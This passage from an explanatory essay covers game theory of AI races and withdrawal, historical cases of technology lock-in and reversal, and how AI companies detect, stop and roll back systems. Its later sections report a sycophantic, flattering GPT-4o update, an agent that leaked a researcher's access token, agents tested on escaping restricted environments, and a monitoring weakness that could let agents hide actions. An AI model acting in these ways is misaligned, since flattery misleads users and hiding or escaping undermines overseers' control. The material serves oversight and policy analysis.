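by leading instead of following. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the player gives itself an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival 75%, the premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1. That pays for the whole investment, so the player will race for AGI of any positive value. The more it fears catastrophe, the more eager it is to go first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each of two rivals can sincerely believe that it is the safer one, and at least one of them will be wrong.

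### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to make the leader deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Because this penalty falls on the leader alone, it does not cancel out. To raise the race threshold from 1.25 to 11.25, the penalty for an unsafe system would have to be 40, twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, but a penalty of 10 would still raise the threshold to 3.75.

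This proposal differs from the formula, in which the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, the leader loses its deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. A leader with a certificate would keep its deposit even if its system were dangerous. In practice, the deposit would enforce a certification rule, and would work only as well as the tests behind the certificate.

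The other remedy is to share the value of a safe AGI. If the follower were guaranteed four-ninths of it, the race threshold would also rise to 11.25. At that value both players would just break even, so neither would have a reason to hurry. Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an agreement made in advance to share exceptional profits from AI. This seems plausible between companies under the same courts, but less so between states if, as Tan assumes, the winner gains complete dominance, because the loser could not make the winner pay.

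### If nobody has deployed yet

Tan compares leading with following. The table below uses the same numbers as before and adds the case where neither player deploys and both get zero, at least for now. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first incurs the cost.

| One player's expected payoff | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is worth 4: wait | 0 | −4 |
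| AGI is worth 4: try to deploy | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| AGI is worth 8: wait | 0 | −4 |
| AGI is worth 8: try to deploy | 1.4 | −1.3 |

When AGI is worth 4, the players are in a *coordination game*, in which each should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects its rival to wait. Restraint can therefore last inside Tan's suicide region as long as each side trusts the other. When AGI is worth 8, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by deploying whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited, so trust alone cannot sustain restraint.

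The size of the catastrophe determines which of these games the players are in. If AGI is worth 8 and a frightening accident convinces both players that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30 instead of 20, deploying alone becomes worth −0.6, and waiting together is then stable. A warning could therefore slow the race, provided both sides take it seriously and each knows that the other does.

Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a player should assume that its rival is going ahead. This claim about what the players expect may well be true, but it does not follow from the payoffs. Tan also leaves it to later research to estimate the value of the option to wait. That value could be considerable, because Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. In Tan's formula, doubling the time that gave an 80% chance of safety raises the chance to 96%. If AGI is worth 4, the two players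 together expect to lose 5.8 by deploying now but to gain 1.24 by deploying after the longer wait.

The cancellation also depends on the danger being the same whether or not a player holds back. Suppose a rival under less pressure would take more time, raising its chance of deploying safely from 80% to 90%. The expected loss from following would then be 2 instead of 4, and the race threshold would rise from 1.25 to 3.75. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to the view that each country should race whatever its rival does, because racing leaves less time for caution and makes the rival more likely to race as well. It is uncertain how much a country's restraint would affect its rival, but Tan's result holds only if restraint has no effect on the danger.

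Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for stable restraint. Two countries each choose a careful or a fast approach to developing AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either goes fast, both pay a shared cost c. A careful country facing a fast one has a chance x of winning, which is less than a half. Neither country has a reason to abandon mutual restraint if

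(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains, on average, by speeding up while its rival stays careful. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country would win a quarter of the time, then speeding up gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. Restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 2.

In both this model and Tan's, once one country has sped up, the other should too, because the shared cost is then unavoidable and no longer affects its choice. The cost deters a country only from speeding up first. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that each country needs a reliable way to check what the other is doing.

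They also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is only 1, so that a country could gain 1 overall by speeding up alone. Restraint can still last if it brings larger gains in the meantime. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to bring in at least 0.11 more per round than speeding up alone. When the chance is 50%, it has to bring in at least 1 more. So an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may break down as it gets close. It also isn't obvious that restraint would bring larger gains at all, since faster developers usually have better products to sell. Root (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, suggesting in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that countries may have reason to cooperate if the risks build up over time.

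### Getting out

Stopping a system already in use is a different problem from deciding when to start. Economists have studied exit mostly in markets too small for all the firms in them. Every firm loses money and hopes that another will leave first, a contest known as a *war of attrition*. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) found that in 3,800 laboratory contests, the less efficient firm tended to leave, at about the time theory predicted. One departure solves the problem in such a market, because the firm that leaves stops losing money and the firm that stays becomes profitable.

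If two firms are running dangerous AI systems and only one withdraws, that firm loses its customers and its position but is still exposed to the other firm's system. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B stays | Firm B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays | −2, −2 | 8, −6 |
| Firm A withdraws | −6, 8 | 0, 0 |

Both firms would rather withdraw together than stay together. But if B stays, A gets −2 by staying and −6 by withdrawing. If B withdraws, A gets 8 by staying and 0 by withdrawing. A does better by staying in either case, and so does B. When both firms are staying, withdrawing lowers A's payoff by 4 if A does it alone but raises it by 2 if B withdraws too. A firm may therefore know that its system is harmful and still not use a perfectly reliable shutdown mechanism.

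An unconditional promise to withdraw makes things worse, because it offers the rival 8 for staying. But a firm can't lose by promising to withdraw only if its rival does too, as long as the rival keeps its word. If B refuses to make the same promise, A stays and gets −2, as it would have anyway. If B makes it, both withdraw and get zero.

Each firm would gain by cheating, though. Suppose A secretly keeps its system running and B has a chance d of noticing at once and returning to the market. A's expected payoff is then 8 × (1 − d) − 2d, which is below zero only if d is above 80%. The firms need to withdraw at the same time, watch each other closely and be able to return quickly. A firm that deletes its model and dismisses its staff cannot threaten to return, so its rival has less to fear from cheating. Easy restarts therefore also help deter cheating, although they make it easier for a cheat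 to resume. How rivals could check a joint halt in practice is a separate and harder question.

The firms could also agree that only one of them withdraws. The firm that stays gets 8 and could pay the other 7, leaving each with 1, which is better for both than withdrawing together. This might make sense if the only problem were too many AI companies. It doesn't help if the systems are dangerous, because one firm would still be running its system and the payoffs leave out the harm to everyone else.

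Companies sometimes stop on their own, as OpenAI did in 2026, but they give up far less in a short pause than in leaving a market. A commitment to stop for as long as necessary is harder to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause its work if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but Qi reports that it dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can hold when they are public and rivals can detect a breach. A conditional withdrawal also depends on both.

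More competitors make both problems worse. Each additional developer in Qi's model strengthens the incentive to release early, so the usual aim of competition law conflicts with safety. Conditional withdrawal also gets harder, because one refusal can keep everyone in the market. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, two will both agree 81% of the time, but ten will all agree only 35% of the time. An agreement that takes effect once the largest few have joined would be easier to reach, as long as the developers outside it could not quickly catch up.

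## Past technologies that became hard to reverse, and one that was reversed

People have struggled to give up technologies even when nobody was racing to build them. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general problem the *dilemma of control*. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

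In the running example, a harmful system causes a loss of 60, so rolling it back makes sense only if that costs less than 60. Suppose the cost of reversing starts at 10 and doubles every year. An operator that discovers the harm in the second year can still gain by rolling back, but by the fourth year rolling back would cost more than the loss it prevents.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could still correct once a technology was in wide use. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, and he blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) sets out and questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The dilemma assumes that knowledge comes late, after the power to act on it has faded. But leaders sometimes know the danger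 early and go ahead anyway, and reversing sometimes gets easier with time.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

A technology can become entrenched through ordinary choices that are sensible for each person who makes them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all users value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value them the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later. Users choose one at a time, in random order, and never switch.

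If five people have chosen A and two have chosen B, the next person who naturally prefers B would get 10 + 2 = 12 from B but 8 + 5 = 13 from A. That person chooses A, which extends its lead. Once either technology leads by more than 2, every later user chooses it, and the improvement its rival would need to attract users keeps growing.

| A's lead over B | Improvement B needs to attract people who prefer B | Improvement B needs to attract people who prefer A |
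|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| 10 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 100 | more than 98 | more than 102 |

With these numbers, the market locks in after about six users on average if indifferent users choose by coin toss. The technology the first user picks wins 71% of the time, though neither technology is better overall.

The winning technology can also be the worse one. Suppose all users are alike, and A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adopter, while B would be worth 8 and gain 3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone else. The tenth user gets 19 from A but would have got 35 from B if the first nine had chosen it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains why governments find this hard to correct. A small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect, while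 a large one may drive out the winner and lock in the subsidized technology instead.

Arthur's model assumes that both technologies are freely available and that no company promotes either of them, so lock-in can happen even when nobody is trying to beat a rival. It does require the benefits of adoption to keep growing. If they level off, the two technologies may share the market indefinitely.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

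A *MIRV* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) system lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968, partly to overwhelm the anti-missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first because one missile can carry enough warheads to destroy several enemy missiles. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys. In 1969, American arms-control officials predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its largest missiles. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile. The officials saw the need to control MIRVs while it was still easy, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to controlling them.

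*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that there was little time to act on the warning. Each side could use satellites and radar to check from a distance that the other was not running flight tests. Once a country had finished testing, however, it could put MIRVs on its missiles without changing how they looked from outside. Checking would then require inspectors at the missile sites, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. The United States had tested its land-based MIRVs seven times by June 1969, planned 21 more tests over the following year, and finished testing in the summer of 1970.

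In 1969 Gerard Smith, head of the US arms-control agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were and ban both MIRVs and anti-missile defences. The decision on the American side was President Richard Nixon's, although a ban also needed Soviet agreement. Nixon forbade Smith to offer the proposal to the Soviet Union.

In April 1970, under pressure from Congress to ban the weapon, the White House proposed a ban that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. The proposal required on-site inspection and banned testing and deployment but not production, so American factories could have kept making a weapon that the Soviet Union was not allowed to test. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up.

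A ban would have ended a US technical lead that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep. MIRVs were also cheap. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, later wrote that they added warheads without a costly expansion of the missile force, at a time when the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year. The lead lasted about four years. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973, deployed them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

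In May 1973, Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing land-based MIRVs while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the implications of MIRVs. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, doubts this account in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He argues that everyone involved knew what would follow, and that the main causes of deployment were Soviet competition and the desire to be able to destroy the other side's missiles. He thinks domestic politics and the difficulty of checking compliance with a ban mattered less.

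Kissinger's aide William Hyland said the refusal to ban MIRVs damaged American security, but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome the Pentagon's opposition to a ban and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept one. He may have been right, but nobody found out, because Nixon never let his negotiators make an offer that the Soviet Union had much reason to accept.

The two countries tried to reverse course much later. START II, a treaty they signed in 1993, banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*. Russia made the treaty conditional on American approval of related agreements on missile defence, but the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* notes that Congress never voted on the whole package. On June 13, 2002, the United States withdrew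 from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia abandoned START II the next day, so the ban never took effect. The treaty that replaced it did not include the ban, so Russia could keep its ageing multiple-warhead missiles in service.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use *light-water reactors*, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

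*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses the history of light water reactors to illustrate the theory that early adoption can entrench an inferior technology. The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

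Governments had most of the power to change course, because they paid for much of the early development. In the 1950s they could have funded a second design to the same standard and accepted some delay. That opportunity shrank gradually, as each new light-water plant gave engineers, suppliers and regulators more experience with the same design. A rival then had to offer a larger improvement to be chosen, much as in Arthur's model. Competition contributed only indirectly, through the Navy's demand for submarines that could stay underwater for long periods. A design that suited a submarine became the usual choice on land.

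It is hard to know how much was lost. Cowan reports that light-water reactors are considered inferior, but the comparison is between a mature technology and designs that never received the same investment. Companies might have found costly faults in those designs too if they had built hundreds of them.

A country locked into one kind of reactor could also give up reactors altogether. Germany, which could get electricity in other ways, closed its last three reactors, all light-water designs, in April 2023. Arthur's model cannot represent that choice, because everyone in it has to adopt one technology or the other.

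### The QWERTY keyboard

Early typewriters had many different keyboards, often in alphabetical order. Christopher Sholes found that his machine's typing bars jammed with this arrangement, so in 1873 he rearranged the letters to make the bars for most words come from different directions. The top row of the new layout began with QWERTY. Remington made about 1,000 of the machines. According to Arthur's 1983 paper, employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. Other manufacturers then adopted it.

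In 1932, August Dvorak invented a keyboard layout that supporters reported to be 35% faster than QWERTY. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY a famous example of a market that had settled on an inferior standard and could not switch. Arthur used the same example.

The evidence that QWERTY is inferior turned out to be weak. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined records of typing experiments and found virtually no support for the claim. A 1944 US Navy study had reported that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became up to 75% faster, but it compared dissimilar groups and measured them differently. The Navy used the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY group's speeds over the first four days and the last four, which hid some of that group's improvement. In 1956, a test by the General Services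 Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout* on the blog Interesting Thing of the Day.

Any employer could have switched to the new layout without waiting for others. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and a typist spends 20 hours a week at the keyboard. If the new layout is 35% faster, it saves about five hours a week and recovers the retraining time in 19 weeks, which plenty of employers would have accepted. If it is only 3% faster, recovering that time takes more than three years, and most typists should keep the old layout.

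People can still switch from QWERTY, since anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings. Most don't bother, probably because they would gain little. Lock-in means that switching is too hard even when something better is available, and QWERTY's near-universal use does not establish that.

### The phase-out of CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Whole industries already depended on CFCs, but governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol has since stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes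 for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

The governments of the producing countries jointly held this option, and a few chemical companies strongly influenced what it would cost to use. The largest, DuPont, had a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that the company had identified a replacement for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how the industry first opposed binding international rules and later supported them. Jehn (2026) points out that the big producers changed their position only after finding substitutes.

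Those substitutes were not ready to replace CFCs in 1987. According to MIT Technology Review, DuPont spent $500 million developing them over the next few years, and by the early 1990s DuPont and its rivals were supplying equipment makers. So the prospect of substitutes made the treaty possible, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Reversing course became easier as the evidence of harm grew, which is the opposite of what Collingridge feared.

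Competition between producers also helped, because the rules applied to all of them. A company that gave up CFCs on its own would have had to sell an expensive substitute while its competitors sold a cheap, familiar product. Under a general ban, its customers had to switch too. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that regulation offered DuPont a better market for their replacements.

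Jehn writes that Japan, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had large CFC producers and resisted controls, and that many developing countries wanted to keep the option of using CFCs later. The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption more time, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help them switch.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members and later stopped exporting to them, so non-members could not sell to the main markets or buy from the main producers. Only 46 countries ratified the agreement at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The agreement could start small because outsiders could not easily replace the members' production. Every country had joined by 2009.

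The negotiators also did not have to settle everything at once. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that a 1985 convention had set up research and monitoring but no controls. The 1987 protocol covered just five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and required rich countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. But it let members tighten the limits on those chemicals as the science changed, without ratifying a new treaty each time. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

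The phase-out stopped production of CFCs but could not remove those already released. They stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the ozone hole still opens over Antarctica each spring. If governments had waited for another 20 years of growing production, they could still have closed the factories, but not removed the extra gas. Some substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

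### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases don't show how often attempts to reverse a technology succeed, because writers on lock-in tend to pick famous failures and writers on treaties tend to pick the Montreal Protocol. Suppose governments tried to withdraw 100 technologies and succeeded with 80. Someone who picked three of the failures and one of the successes would see a success rate of 25% instead of 80%. To estimate the real rate, a researcher would first need to list the technologies that governments had seriously tried to withdraw, and only then check what happened to them. The list would include leaded petrol and asbestos, which many countries gave up after decades of use.

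The cases are better evidence about causes. MIRVs are the closest match to competition between states over AI. Rivals could watch them at an early stage, but checking them later was much harder. AI models go through a similar change when training ends. That supports Barnett's case for acting before a dangerous model exists. It also suggests that the leader will be reluctant to act then, because that is when it has the most to give up.

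However, Nixon and Brezhnev each controlled their country's missile programme. The US president does not control American AI companies to the same degree, and a missile test is much easier to recognise than a new training method that needs less compute. A lead in AI may also last only months, which would make it easier to give up unless whoever is ahead believes that a few months would be decisive, as many people in the industry do.

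The history of light-water reactors suggests that an early government purchase can shape a technology long after the original purpose stops mattering. Similarly, an army or a hospital system that builds its procedures around one type of AI may make that type cheaper and more familiar for everyone else. The dispute over QWERTY is a reason to check claims of lock-in carefully. A bank that uses one AI supplier everywhere may be locked in, or it may have no reason to leave. To tell which, one can estimate what switching would cost the bank and what it would gain.

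The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful case, but AI lacks some of the features that made it work. CFC users had to keep buying the chemical, so closing the factories eventually ended most use. People who already have a model's weights can keep using it without the developer. AI chips are more like CFCs, since a few companies make most of the advanced ones. However, chips keep working for years after production stops.

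Substitutes are also harder to find for AI. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold, but AI developers sell greater capability, which may be what a halt would have to limit. Existing models could be the substitute for some customers. If an agreement banned training more capable models but let companies sell existing ones, a business that uses AI to answer letters would lose little. A developer whose value depends on its next model would lose much more and, unlike DuPont, would have no obvious replacement to sell.

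Governments also had time. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries took nine more to end production. Leading AI developers now release new models every few months, so if governments wait for a serious accident before looking for substitutes and drafting trade rules, the systems they mean to stop could already have spread.

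## Stopping and rolling back inside one company

To stop an AI system running on a developer's own computers, someone first has to detect a problem and order a halt. Staff or software then end the running jobs and cancel the system's access to other computers. If customers depend on the system, the company also has to restore an earlier version and check that everything worked. A mistake during this process can leave the company worse off than if it had done nothing.

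### Detecting a problem and ending the job

Dangerous behaviour is hard to detect partly because it is rare. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and ten of them go badly wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a slower second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, staff will see about eight true alarms and ten false ones, which they can handle. But the second check also raises the number of bad tasks missed each day from one to about two.

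After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to several layers. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Previously, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools.

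OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If staff had to prove the danger before stopping, the most ambiguous cases would run the longest.

Control Room then ends the job by cutting it off from the model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which takes time to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. The system covers all of the company's frontier-model research, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw the services it offers customers.

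Cutting off the model does not undo what it has already done. An agent may have started a program that keeps running after the model is cut off, and staff have to find and end that program separately. Agents also use *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. TechSpot reported that an internal OpenAI model had published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. Even after the model's job ended, anyone who found that token could have used it until someone revoked it. Credentials that expire after an hour limit this danger even if nobody notices the leak. Staff should also save the agent's records before they wipe anything, or they may never learn what else they need to undo.

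All of this assumes that the model does nothing to prevent the stop.

### Putting the old version back

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to two posts on OpenAI's website, the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. People used the faulty version for roughly four days, though the stopgap made it less harmful for the last two.

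The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous version and could run it for hundreds of millions of people. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly. Preserving weights costs little and prevents a permanent loss, but running a stored model for customers also requires chips, software that can still run it, and the instructions and safety filters that its developer built around it. After two years, engineers may have replaced most of these.

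Customers' systems change too. A hospital may rewrite its software to suit a new model, or store records in a form that the old one cannot read. The safest arrangement is to keep the previous version running on a small scale and regularly send it some real work, so that the company finds any incompatibility early. A full set of spare chips would make rollback faster but roughly double the cost of running the service. A company without spare chips has to take chips from the new version as it moves customers back, so its rollback will be gradual.

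After a rollback or a repair, the company needs to check that the problem has gone. OpenAI tested new safeguards for one of its long-running agents by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible test of a repair, but it covers only failures the company already knows about.

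### Releasing in stages

*Staged release* means giving a new system to a few users first and adding more as evidence of its safety builds up. It makes rollback easier because everyone else is still using the old version. It also limits how much harm the company does before it notices a problem.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a new version does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000. If the developer gives the new version 1% of the conversations for three days, it can expect three harmful conversations on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Releasing the version to everyone for the same three days would produce about 300. But if the harm occurs only once in ten million conversations, the three-day trial has a 0.3% chance of producing it, while a full release would cause it about once every ten days.

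Even when harm occurs during a trial, the developer may not recognise it. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, as people often do when flattered. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it went by the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same false reassurance.

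Developers can also divide the process into stages before any customer is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, where models work in closed environments, from use by the company's own staff and from release to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that training takes place offline and that the company's systems automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping a model during research delays the company's work, and stopping it after public release also loses customers.

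Staging gives much less protection when a developer publishes weights. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse between releases. It could have held back the larger models, but it could not have withdrawn any it had already published.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

A company can have the old version ready, install it quickly and still make things worse. Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, did this on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order against the firm.

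Knight was adding a feature to the software that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The new code reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders without end.

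The firm installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg.

Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

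Once trading began, the technical team looked for the fault while the system continued to send orders. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers now ran Power Peg. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

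The old code had been harmless for years only because no order carried its flag. Knight restored the code but not the conditions that had made it safe. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by returning to last year's model after connecting its product to customers' email and bank accounts. The old model may have a good record only because it never had that access.

Knight also tried to repair the system before stopping it. Disconnecting all eight servers would have interrupted its customers' business but worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. People who don't yet understand a fault will struggle to choose the right repair, so they should first stop the system in a way that requires no diagnosis.

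### Rules that cover every trading firm

Since January 2018, European Union rules have required every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one without stopping them all. Before deploying a new algorithm, firms must set limits on it, such as how many exchanges it can trade on. They must also review their systems every year.

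Because the rules apply to every firm, none can undercut its competitors by spending less on the ability to stop. Having that ability also doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage, since the firm loses business only when it stops. AI developers could accept a similar rule more easily than a requirement to slow down.

This kind of kill function cancels only unfilled orders. By the time Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and it lost money getting out of those positions. Similarly, an AI developer that stops an agent from sending more emails cannot unsend the ones people have read.

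A rule requiring controls also does not guarantee that they work. An American rule already required brokers like Knight to have controls against erroneous orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

### How often to test a stop

Engineers in chemical plants face a similar problem with emergency valves. A valve that closes only in an emergency can break without anyone noticing, because for years nobody needs it. They estimate its average chance of failing on demand as

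hidden failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2.

The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between tests, so on average the device stays broken for half the interval. If hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, the average chance of failure is 1% with annual tests and about 10% with tests every ten years.

A software stop probably breaks more often than a valve because engineers keep changing the systems around it. Suppose their changes disable the stop twice a year on average.

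| Time between tests | Chance of failing on demand, 0.02 faults a year | Chance of failing on demand, 2 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.02% | 2% |
| One month | 0.08% | 8% |
| One year | 1% | 57% |
| Ten years | 9% | 95% |

The table uses the exact formula because the simple one overstates the danger when faults are likely to arise between tests. If an AI developer tests its stop mechanism once a year, as might be reasonable for a valve, the mechanism could be broken more than half the time.

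The test also has to cover the whole process. If annual tests miss one kind of fault in ten, those faults build up until someone runs a complete test. For the valve, ten years without a complete test would raise the average failure chance from 1% to about 1.9%. A developer that tests its stop only on a small, idle cluster may also be leaving some faults undetected.

A backup helps if it doesn't share the main system's weaknesses. If two independent stops each fail 10% of the time, both will fail together only 1% of the time. If a tenth of the faults disable both at once, that rises to nearly 2%. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, the manual one still worked, though far too late. The automatic shutdown had the kind of hidden fault that tests are supposed to find before an emergency.

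### What AI companies have promised and done

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to define how much risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. But the companies set their own limits and did not promise to maintain or test any particular means of stopping. Fortune noted in July 2026 that EU law now requires frontier developers to adopt safety policies of this general kind.

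OpenAI's pause after the failed shutdown in September 2026 was a larger test of a company's willingness to stop. TechSpot reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and running the most capable models with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

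A company that checks its own repairs can miss problems, and it has a reason to declare the repairs finished. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified this.

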